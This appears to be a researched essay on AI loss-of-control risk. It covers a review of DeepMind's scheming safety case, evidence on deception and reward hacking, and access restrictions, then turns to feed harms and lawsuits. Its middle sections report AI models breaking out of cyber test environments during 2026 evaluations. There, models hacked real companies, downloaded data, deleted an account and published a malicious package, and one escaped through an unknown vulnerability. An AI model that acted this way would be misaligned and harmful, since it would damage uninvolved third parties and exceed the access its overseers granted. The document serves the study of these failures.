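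*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) is a critique of this case by six outside reviewers, who spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praise DeepMind for publishing the argument and for being unusually explicit about its structure. They couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research.

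The reviewers' most basic complaint is that DeepMind never defined severe harm. In other work, the company had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers argued that nobody can check a safety claim without knowing what it rules out. They set their own threshold at a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

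They then looked for severe harm that had required no stealth at all, and offered two examples:

- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use. It sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.
- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses came to $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

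Nobody hid anything in either case. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the deciding factors were privileged access to important systems and the failure of ordinary controls. They take this as evidence against DeepMind's premise that humans under normal oversight can't cause severe harm.

Only the CrowdStrike case meets the reviewers' definition, since Knight lost less than half of their $1 billion threshold. A defender of DeepMind could also object that both cases were accidents, while the safety case is about a model that covertly pursues the wrong objectives. A company that misses honest mistakes may still be good at catching saboteurs. The distinction is fair, but the premise as the review states it still fails, because a misaligned model could also cause damage through one bad change that its overseers accept.

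Knight's losses also show a gap in the five-step argument, because stopping a faulty system limits the harm only if people do it quickly enough. Knight's program had no way of resisting the people who noticed and stopped it, but it lost an average of about $10 million a minute before they did.

The reviewers also found little support for the analogy with human employees. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that relied on intuition, with no formal threat model or worked examples. They also doubted that oversight designed for people would work for AI systems, which work faster, can all make the same error at once, and may produce more output than anyone can read. Human overseers also get tired of alerts and come to trust the machine.

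The situational awareness half of the requirement rests on an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. According to the reviewers, these show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm.

The reviewers rated the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat higher. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the abilities in actual use. The conclusion may also soon be out of date, because the developer is working to build the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a product more useful.

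None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Barrett and colleagues say that the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind.

### An engagement-ranked feed as a test

DeepMind limited its claim to the use of one model inside Google, so it did not have to account for social media. But if severe harm from misalignment requires situational awareness, that should hold for any system, and a social media feed is a good test case. The network that ranks posts on X has no information about what X is, who runs it or whether anyone might switch it off. It only predicts human responses, which Carlsmith lists among the tasks that don't seem to need agentic planning or strategic awareness.

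So either feeds can't do severe harm or the requirement is false, depending on how severe harm is defined. If it means disempowering humanity, as it does for Carlsmith, feeds are not a counter-example, because nobody thinks a feed will do that by outwitting people. The reviewers set a far lower threshold, but it requires a single incident, and a feed's effects build up slowly. If Vendrov and Nixon's guess of a million healthy years lost annually were correct, each year's loss would equal all the remaining healthy years of 25,000 people who had 40 each. That still would not count as severe under the reviewers' definition, because it would not have happened in a single incident. The same would be true of pricing software that cost each of 50 million drivers €20 a year, a total of €1 billion.

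There is good reason to define severe harm by incident, because engineers can investigate an incident and assign a cause to it, which nobody can do for a guess like the million years. But this definition leaves out most of the harm a simple optimiser with a huge audience could do, so anyone who uses it to conclude that only advanced systems cause severe harm has partly assumed that conclusion.

The feed also casts doubt on the step about correction. People can correct a feed, as X did by raising one weight, but only if someone sees the harm, is able to stop it and wants to. Harm to a society is hard to see, and the company that can stop it earns money from the attention the feed attracts. A feed could therefore go on doing harm for years without any ability to resist correction. Governments and courts can step in, but they are slower and usually have less information than the company.

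The hospital tool's manufacturer, by contrast, had little reason to keep the old target, since a less biased product was presumably no harder to sell. A feed has no more power to resist correction than the hospital tool had, but it is harder to fix because the fix would cost its owner more.

Owners' incentives change with the size of the harm, which partly protects Carlsmith's position from this objection. A company can profit while its product does a billion dollars of damage to other people, but not from a catastrophe that also harms its own staff, customers and shareholders, so nearly everyone would want such a system stopped. The claim that severe harm needs advanced abilities is therefore most convincing for the very worst outcomes and gets weaker as the definition of "severe" gets broader. Even for those outcomes, it assumes that owners recognise the danger in time. Carlsmith doesn't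 take their good judgement for granted, since he lists competition, and costs that fall on outsiders, among the factors that could lead people to deploy dangerous systems.

### Which of the abilities current models have

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that other researchers have linked to loss of control. Five of these properties match abilities on the list by Bengio and colleagues, but the paper does not rate theory of mind or oversight evasion separately. Three of its authors independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote.

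The evidence that models have these abilities turned out to be thin:

| Ability | Rating of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Deception | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from training that looked successful), reward hacking (scoring well through unintended shortcuts) and self-preservation were also rated "weakly plausible", as was loss of control overall. This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. It means that some studies found the property but had serious limitations, such as an artificial setting. Only two studies examined replication, and their results conflicted.

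The rating for situational awareness is surprising because Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. The findings differ partly because the two teams define awareness differently. Uuk and colleagues included a model's knowledge of what it is, and they worried that a model might answer questions about itself correctly by repeating memorised text. Their rating would also become "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. A safety case that relied on a model's lack of situational awareness would first have to settle how to define and score that awareness.

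These ratings may also understate what models can do. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind today's. Uuk and colleagues also point out that nobody can responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties, so researchers may never get strong evidence that a model has them, even if it does. On the other hand, the review selected studies partly for how influential they were, which probably favoured striking positive results.

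At least one ability has clearly advanced since February, when Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not operate autonomously for long and reliably failed at longer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

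That is strong evidence of agentic ability, and hacking is one of the tasks Carlsmith lists under advanced capability. It is much weaker evidence on whether the models could act despite correction. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. Nobody was trying to stop the models, so they did not need to deceive anyone or evade oversight.

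## The view that access matters more than ability

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case traced the losses at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike to privileged access and failed controls. Some researchers think the harm an AI system can do likewise depends mainly on what people connect it to and trust it with.

An AI system can cause harm without direct access to the systems affected if people trust its advice. Bonifield (2026) reported in The Verge that a Meta engineer used an internal AI agent to analyse a question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent also posted a reply by itself, and its advice was wrong. An employee relied on the advice, and as a result Meta employees had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours, though Meta said that nobody mishandled the user data.

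### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish intelligence from power, or the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that AI's effects depend on its power. People today have much the same brains as people 20,000 years ago, but they can flatten a hill in a week because they have diggers, fuel and planning permission. Similarly, a model that could run a power station better than its engineers has no power over the station until the owner connects it to the controls.

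If access matters more than ability, an AI system's ability turns into power through human decisions to buy, connect and authorise it, and people can refuse at each point. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, summarises their view as being that control lies mainly with people and organisations. They expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of people's jobs. They don't apply this view to "superintelligent" AI, an idea they consider incoherent in its usual form.

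People who worry about takeover will point out that hacking and persuasion, which Carlsmith lists among the abilities that bring real power, are ways of getting access that nobody granted. The distinction between intelligence and power therefore works better for a system that can use only what its owner gives it than for one that is good at getting more. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take a position in between. They say that AI systems that don't surpass people at everything can still be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

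### The case for restricting permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) would prefer rules based on capability, but in *The Loss of Control Playbook* they focus on access because experts don't agree on which abilities loss of control requires or at what level. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge this disagreement. Researchers also disagree about the smaller skills that make up each ability, for instance whether a system must copy itself to pose the danger associated with autonomous replication and adaptation.

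In 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set their own thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's first threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was that people had already used a model to speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate. A regulator who wanted to hold both companies to one standard would struggle to compare the two, because the first describes a skill and the second a result.

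Stix and colleagues therefore turn to three things that people can decide today without settling any of this. Deployment context is how a system is used and in what setting. A model that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from the same model in a targeting system. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or a means of running code. Permissions are what it is authorised to do with them. A system that can open a social media site, for example, might be permitted only to read posts. Affordances and permissions together are usually called access.

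Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle complaints and connects it to a payment system that refunds at most £50 per complaint. With 200 complaints a day, the agent can't refund more than £10,000 a day, whether the model is stupid, brilliant or trying to ruin the shop. This approach is appealing because the owner can calculate that ceiling without knowing which of these the model is, whereas no capability test could provide it. If a manager raises the limit to £5,000, the ceiling rises to £1 million a day, although the model hasn't changed.

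Stix and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, under which each system gets only the access its task requires. They would also rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

Proponents of this view acknowledge that restrictions make a system less useful, so companies and governments will be tempted to relax them as models improve. They also acknowledge that a more advanced system might persuade people to give it more access, or find a way round the limits. In the shop example, the £10,000 ceiling fails if the agent can talk the manager into raising it.

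For these reasons they expect society to eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has, or can get, enough ability and access to cause loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They think it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat. But they give no probabilities, and without a rate of failure it is hard to know how soon "eventually" might be.

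The case for restricting permissions is about what to regulate, and it could be right even if ability matters more than access. People can restrict an AI system's access without knowing how capable it is, but its ability helps determine whether the restrictions hold.

### Accumulative risk

Access can also build up over years, as people hand over one decision after another, and end in passive loss of control.

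The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls one version of the idea accumulative risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as less severe disruptions gradually weakening a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

Suppose a country can get through a week-long power cut because shops accept cash, people believe official radio broadcasts and neighbours help each other. Over ten years, shops stop taking cash because AI systems handle payments so well. Fake broadcasts make people distrust the radio, and engagement-ranked feeds set neighbours against each other. None of these changes is a catastrophe by itself, but when a storm cuts the power for a week, people can't buy food, don't believe official instructions and don't trust their neighbours.

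Gradual loss of control requires very little ability from any single system. *Dimensional Characterization* classes it as unintentional, involving many systems and a level of competence that can vary. A feed and a payment program could both contribute without being able to plan.

The idea requires damage to build up faster than people repair it, which is far from certain. Banks respond to fraud, for example, and after a bad storm, governments often prepare for the next one. The idea is also hard to test before the shock arrives, because a society close to breaking may look much like one that is coping.

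### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a different slow process. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's cooperation. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI systems do the work instead, institutions can carry on without most people's cooperation, and people lose the leverage that came from being able to withhold it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if nobody seizes power, no single advance in AI is transformative, and no AI system is openly hostile.

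The systems in this account must be able to do most of the work for which institutions now need people, at a price that makes replacing those people worthwhile, but they don't need to deceive anyone or know when they are being tested. That is still a great deal of ability, even if it arrives in small steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled before machines could replace most workers, institutions would still need people. Accumulative risk could still be a problem, because the systems that contribute to it already exist.

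### Whether people can take power back

One objection is that people can take back the power they delegate. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation doesn't disempower people while they keep real decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A company that hands its payroll to an accountancy firm still controls its payroll, because it can hire another firm.

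The reply is that people may still have the right to take power back after they have lost the means to do so. Suppose a town council lets an AI system decide housing benefit claims. An officer checks every decision in the first year, but only one in a hundred by the fourth. By the eighth year, everyone who knew how to assess a claim has retired. The council can still switch the system off at any time, but if it does, 3,000 families won't get their money that month.

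Sienicki and Sienicki offer a simple way of writing down what has gone wrong:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is how much the AI systems can do at time t that matters, and C_control is people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. G is the gap between the two. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap or say how large it can safely be. The formula still helps describe the council's case, where the gap grew for eight years because the officers left, although the software may not have improved at all.

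The council could solve its problem by training new officers over a year or two and accepting the cost. Reversing the decision is harder for a whole economy. A firm that goes back to human staff may lose business to competitors that don't, so each firm waits for the others. A government could order them all to change at once, but in the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the government doesn't need its citizens much either and has less reason to listen to them. Stix and colleagues add that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can tell when control was lost. So the objection holds as long as someone keeps paying for the ability to reverse the decision, but cost-cutting tends to remove that kind of expense.

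Another common reply is about speed. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary on obedient AI systems that do harm, argues that existing governance assumes human decision-makers at critical points, while AI agents act too fast for people to oversee them. Knight Capital's trading program did act too fast for human oversight, but speed was not the main difficulty in the best-documented agent incidents of 2026, which went on for many hours.

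### Break-ins during tests in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. It described three incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The four incidents involved seven runs of its Claude models.

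All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. As is normal in these tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in the released versions. In Stix and colleagues' terms, the unnoticed internet connection was an affordance, and the instructions left the models' permissions unspecified.

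In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious harm. The fictional company in the model's exercise shared a name with a real one. In four runs, the model got stuck on the intended target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, it also downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. The model described the company as real in its written reasoning, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

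Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to get into the company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that such an upload would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then decided it was in a simulation.

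An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run, the model usually continued the attack, so Anthropic thinks it may have been luck that the model stopped the first time.

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. Meanwhile it broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information. It stopped when it used up its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. This case doesn't quite fit a rule of giving systems as little access as possible, because the problem was partly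 that the model had no working way to stop.

Anthropic reports that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Someone watching could have stopped any of them in time to prevent at least some of the harm, but nobody was watching closely enough. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

### How Anthropic judged its models

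At first Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they reached was simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now said the incidents showed two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, where a model keeps trying to complete a task even if this could do harm.

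The change of mind came partly from an experiment on Mythos 5. Researchers took the results the model had received from other computers during its run and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. The model could tell a real system from a simulated one, but it mostly failed to do so once it was committed to a plan.

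Anthropic called the incidents serious, although it found no sign that the models coordinated with each other, hid what they were doing or had any goal beyond the exercise. On Stix and colleagues' scale for loss of control, the incidents would probably count only as "deviations", harmful events that people can contain fairly easily. The category also includes an earlier case in which an AI agent deleted a company's database after being told not to change the code.

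### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective.

In September, Google also reported three break-ins by its Gemini models, all of which had happened in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional target again had the same name as a real company, and that the internet connection was again unintended. The models used basic hacking techniques and stopped once they recognised that they had entered real companies' systems. They reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test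 gone awry*).

Irregular later confirmed that the breaches disclosed by Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the breaches therefore show a problem with managing suppliers, because they came from one badly configured test environment. In this view, they would have been evidence about capability if four labs had lost control of four models. This correction is useful because a reader of the headlines might have counted four independent failures. But the shared fault doesn't explain why Gemini stopped when it recognised a real company and Opus 4.7 carried on.

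### A weaker model, or no access

To help separate access from ability, we can ask what would have happened in these incidents with a weaker model or a sealed environment. In the table below, a "weaker model" is one that can keep working for hours but knows only basic techniques. The answers are judgements, because nobody has rerun these events on the real internet.

| Incident | Same access, weaker model | Same model, no access |
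|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | Probably much the same | A failed exercise |
| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Probably no upload | No outside harm |
| Research model and one company's application | Possibly the same | No outside harm |
| Early Opus 4.6 and a third party's system | Possibly the same | A stuck exercise |
| Gemini and three companies | Probably much the same | No outside harm |
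| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Probably no escape | The models escaped anyway |

The middle column mostly supports the access view. Anthropic says that the models in its first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and didn't find any complex flaws. The upload in the Mythos 5 case, however, took far more persistence, and a weaker model would probably have given up. The model tried many email providers, looked for a phone number, searched for money to pay for one, and needed about 1,400 actions to publish the package.

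Access makes little difference below a minimum level of ability. Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions to find the real company, and a chatbot from 2023 with the same connection would have lost track of the task long before that.

Above that minimum, a lack of ability may have caused some of the harm. Opus 4.7 looked elsewhere only after it failed against the intended target, and the early Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by mistake. A model better at hacking might have finished both exercises without leaving the test environment.

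Anthropic has some evidence of how other models would behave, from a simulated version of the exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for the older Opus 4.6. The simulation software actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the real rates are probably lower. With the same access, an older model would have been less likely to do harm in this way, but still a risk.

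The right-hand column supports the access view even more strongly, except in the last row. Anthropic believes that none of its own incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. But OpenAI's models started without internet access. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. The agent gained access through its hacking ability, as critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction would expect.

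Ability alone was not enough, though. When Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with exploits easy enough that skill didn't matter, none of its production models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

### Written limits and technical ones

Many agents are useful only if they can go online, so their owners cannot always seal them off and have to rely partly on telling them what they may do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions during it.

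Written limits helped in Anthropic's experiments, but not reliably. Researchers replayed the point at which Opus 4.7 found the real company, and the model went on to interact with the company's site in about 69% of replays. When they added a notice from the site saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and the remaining interactions were mostly to read pages and data. An explicit note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

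Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to stay within the exercise, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Limits that the payment system or the network enforces don't weaken in this way, which is a strong reason to build permissions into the surrounding software instead of leaving them in the instructions.

The incidents have also led to calls for regulation. In an August 2026 letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. A rule requiring a check for an open internet connection before each test would probably have prevented the break-ins that began with Irregular's error. It would not have contained OpenAI's models, which got out through a flaw that nobody knew to check for.

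## The view that companies, not misaligned machines, cause the harm

Some critics of the industry refuse to call an engagement-ranked feed misaligned, because its owner asked for engagement and gets it. In their view, the company causes the harm and the software is only its tool. The case is different when a model breaks into a stranger's computers, because nobody at Anthropic or Google wanted it to do that.

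### The owner got what it asked for

A company that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer on its app, so it designs its feed to hold their attention, and this works. The sceptic sees no gap between what the company wanted and what the feed did.

A state judge in Santa Fe likened Meta to a polluting factory, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The comparison suits this view because people blame the company for waste pumped into a river rather than calling its pumps misaligned. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a court in August that the company consistently put profit before safety and earns nothing from people who put its apps down, as the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports.

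The sceptic also worries that "misaligned" sounds like a technical fault, which companies give to engineers to fix. If managers chose a target knowing what it did to people, better engineering would only make the system hit that target more accurately. The word may also help a company in court by making its decision sound like an accident.

X's change to its reply weight supports the sceptic's view that companies cause the harm. If staff could make the feed less infuriating by editing one number, then leaving that number unchanged was also the company's decision.

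### Economic misalignment

Justin Rosenstein helped create Facebook's like button as a young engineer there. Rosenstein (2026), in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*, says he hoped it would help friends connect. He says it instead became a way to capture attention because addiction was more profitable than connection, a problem he calls "economic misalignment."

He contrasts economic misalignment with technical alignment, which concerns the gaps between what people want, what they ask for and what they get. His example of a technical failure is someone who asks for a clean house and gets one flooded with bleach. In economic misalignment, the machine may do exactly what its owner asks, but the economy rewards the owner for asking for the wrong thing.

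This accepts most of the sceptic's point but keeps the word "misaligned". The social definition that Jha and colleagues describe already allows a feed to be aligned with its owner and misaligned with its users. Much of the disagreement disappears once people say whom the feed is misaligned with.

Rosenstein goes further and says that corporations have been "reward hacking" since the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century boom in American industry. In this view, the firm itself is a misaligned optimiser that uses revenue as a proxy for what communities need. He traces most of the world's big problems to the same cause, but an opinion article cannot establish so broad a claim, and he founded a non-profit that promotes his remedy. A narrower version of the argument is still useful because it explains why replacing one greedy manager might change little. But blaming the economy can excuse managers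 as easily as blaming the algorithm can, even though someone at the company chose the target.

### Would the company have chosen the harm?

We can test both positions by asking whether the company would have gone ahead if it had foreseen the side effects. Imagine a video app whose new ranking program raises viewing time by 3% and reduces teenage users' sleep by 20 minutes a night. In one case, nobody at the company measures sleep, and the managers are appalled when they learn of the loss from a university study and withdraw the program. In another, an analyst reports the lost sleep before the launch, and the managers launch anyway.

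A company's managers might learn before launch that their program makes users lose sleep. If they are appalled, the program was misaligned with its owner as well as its users. If they launch it anyway, the program served its owner well, and the lost sleep was the company's decision. The code is identical in both cases, so inspecting it can't show whether the program was misaligned with its owner. That depends on what people at the company knew and wanted.

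The hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied looks more like an innocent mistake, since its manufacturer confirmed the bias and helped the researchers reduce it. Many real cases are harder to classify, because managers who suspect a harm can choose not to order a study. In negligence cases, courts deal with this by considering what a reasonably careful company would have foreseen.

The answer also depends on how much engagement the company would lose by making the feed safer. Managers might give up 0.1% of viewing time to restore the lost sleep, but not 5%. A company has to measure the loss to find out what it would choose. TikTok ran an experiment of this kind.

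### TikTok's control group

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop it flooding users with harmful content, but kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* that this was a "backtest", a form of A/B test. TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", or how much people kept using the app.

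The details come from a confidential document that TikTok wrote in March 2023 and Bloomberg Businessweek reported on in August 2026. The document describes the decision as a "delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics (quoted in Carville, 2026, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*).

The control group included a 16-year-old boy from New York who died by suicide in February 2022, within a month of being randomly selected. TikTok's reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break the platform's rules, and that almost 10% did break them.

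Ordinary moderation removes individual videos that break the rules, so it would have left most of these in place. Only a change to the ranking could break up thousands of permitted videos on similar themes. TikTok's spokesperson told Businessweek that the company has teams that proactively remove content that violates its guidelines, a response that addresses the 10% but not the 73%.

The document shows that the safeguard was off for the boy's account, but not that he would have lived with it on. In a group of 15 million, some people would have died by suicide whatever they watched. Still, because TikTok assigned accounts to the two groups at random, comparing the groups should at least show how the safeguard changed what people saw.

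Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked for those results in a letter of 19 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). Among their 13 questions, they also asked why TikTok had put minors in the control group, whether it had assessed the risk beforehand, and who had approved the experiment. They also asked whether TikTok had ever dropped or significantly changed a safety feature after finding that it could affect engagement, which is very close to the test of foresight. They gave the company until 1 September to reply.

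TikTok has a partial defence, because it gave the safeguard to 90% of its US users and the senators accept that testing for effectiveness is common practice. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that the company confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep the original experience during its tests. TikTok denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, argues in an amended lawsuit that it does.

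They disagree partly about which baseline to use. The control group lost nothing compared with the month before the change, but it went without a protection that TikTok had ready and gave everyone else.

The size of the group is harder to defend. Suppose 60% of users open the app on a given day. A fall of half a percentage point would then be distinguishable from chance in a single day in a random group of 150,000 people, a hundredth the size of the real control group. TikTok may have wanted to detect smaller or slower changes, but it could probably have learned a lot while exposing far fewer people, and it could have left out the minors.

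So the company accepted some risk to users in order to measure how much it would lose by making the feed safer. It is still unknown whether the company would have kept the old feed for everybody if the loss had been large.

New York has since made the more damaging allegation that thousands of users who tried to turn on safety tools, including one for resetting recommendations, got versions that did nothing (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). If New York proves this, TikTok will find it harder to argue that those users merely kept the original experience, because they had asked for a protection and been led to believe they had it.

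### What juries and judges have decided

Courts have decided only a few of these cases. The table separates what the plaintiffs alleged from what a judge or jury found. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports the two jury verdicts, and Stan's *A Texas judge has found TikTok liable for misleading parents* (2026) reports the Texas ruling.

| Case | Allegation | Finding |
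|---|---|---|
| A 20-year-old woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Social media addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health | Jury, March 2026: both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her |
| New Mexico against Meta | Meta's platforms harm children | Jury, March 2026: they harm children's mental health and safety |
| Texas against TikTok | TikTok misled the public about safety | Judge, September 2026: it did so intentionally |
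| States against Meta, Oakland | Meta knowingly encouraged compulsive use and misled the public about safety | None, because the parties settled |
| New York against TikTok | Tests withheld protection from teenagers | None as of October 2026 |

The Los Angeles jury awarded the woman $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Negligence means a lack of reasonable care, so the jury could find it without proof that anyone wanted to hurt her. But California reserves punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud, which suggests that the jurors thought the conduct was worse than careless.

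The trial judge refused the companies a new trial in June. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too. The New Mexico jury set a penalty of $375 million, and the court also ordered Meta to change its platforms and pay $567 million towards reducing harm to young people in the state. As of July, Meta said it would appeal that verdict.

Meta says that teenagers' mental health is very complex and that nobody can trace it to one app. The Los Angeles verdict doesn't contradict the first claim, because a substantial factor need not be the only one. A verdict about one woman also can't establish how feeds affect users in general, which takes experiments.

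The law also influenced whom the jury could blame. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields US platforms from liability for what other people post, so the woman's lawyers attacked design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that this approach relabels editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects, and disputes the science behind the verdicts. Whether or not the objection succeeds on appeal, a trial about design largely leaves out the people who made the posts.

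### The Meta settlement

The case in Oakland could have tested the claim that Meta knew about the harm and let it continue, but it ended on 26 August, in the second week of the trial, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to about $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to $18 billion. The judge approved the main deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

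The states had accused Meta of knowingly designing features that encouraged compulsive use among young people, misleading the public about safety, and illegally collecting data on children under 13. Meta denied the allegations, and *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the company admitted no wrongdoing. The jury heard testimony from Béjar and from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who defended the company's record, but it never had to decide between their accounts.

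The size of Meta's $17 billion payment is weak evidence of guilt. Meta calculated that it could face penalties of up to $1.4 trillion, although legal experts told the Associated Press that such a sum was unlikely, if not impossible. If Meta took its own figure seriously, a chance of about 1.2% of the full penalty would have justified the payment.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18, including:

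- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
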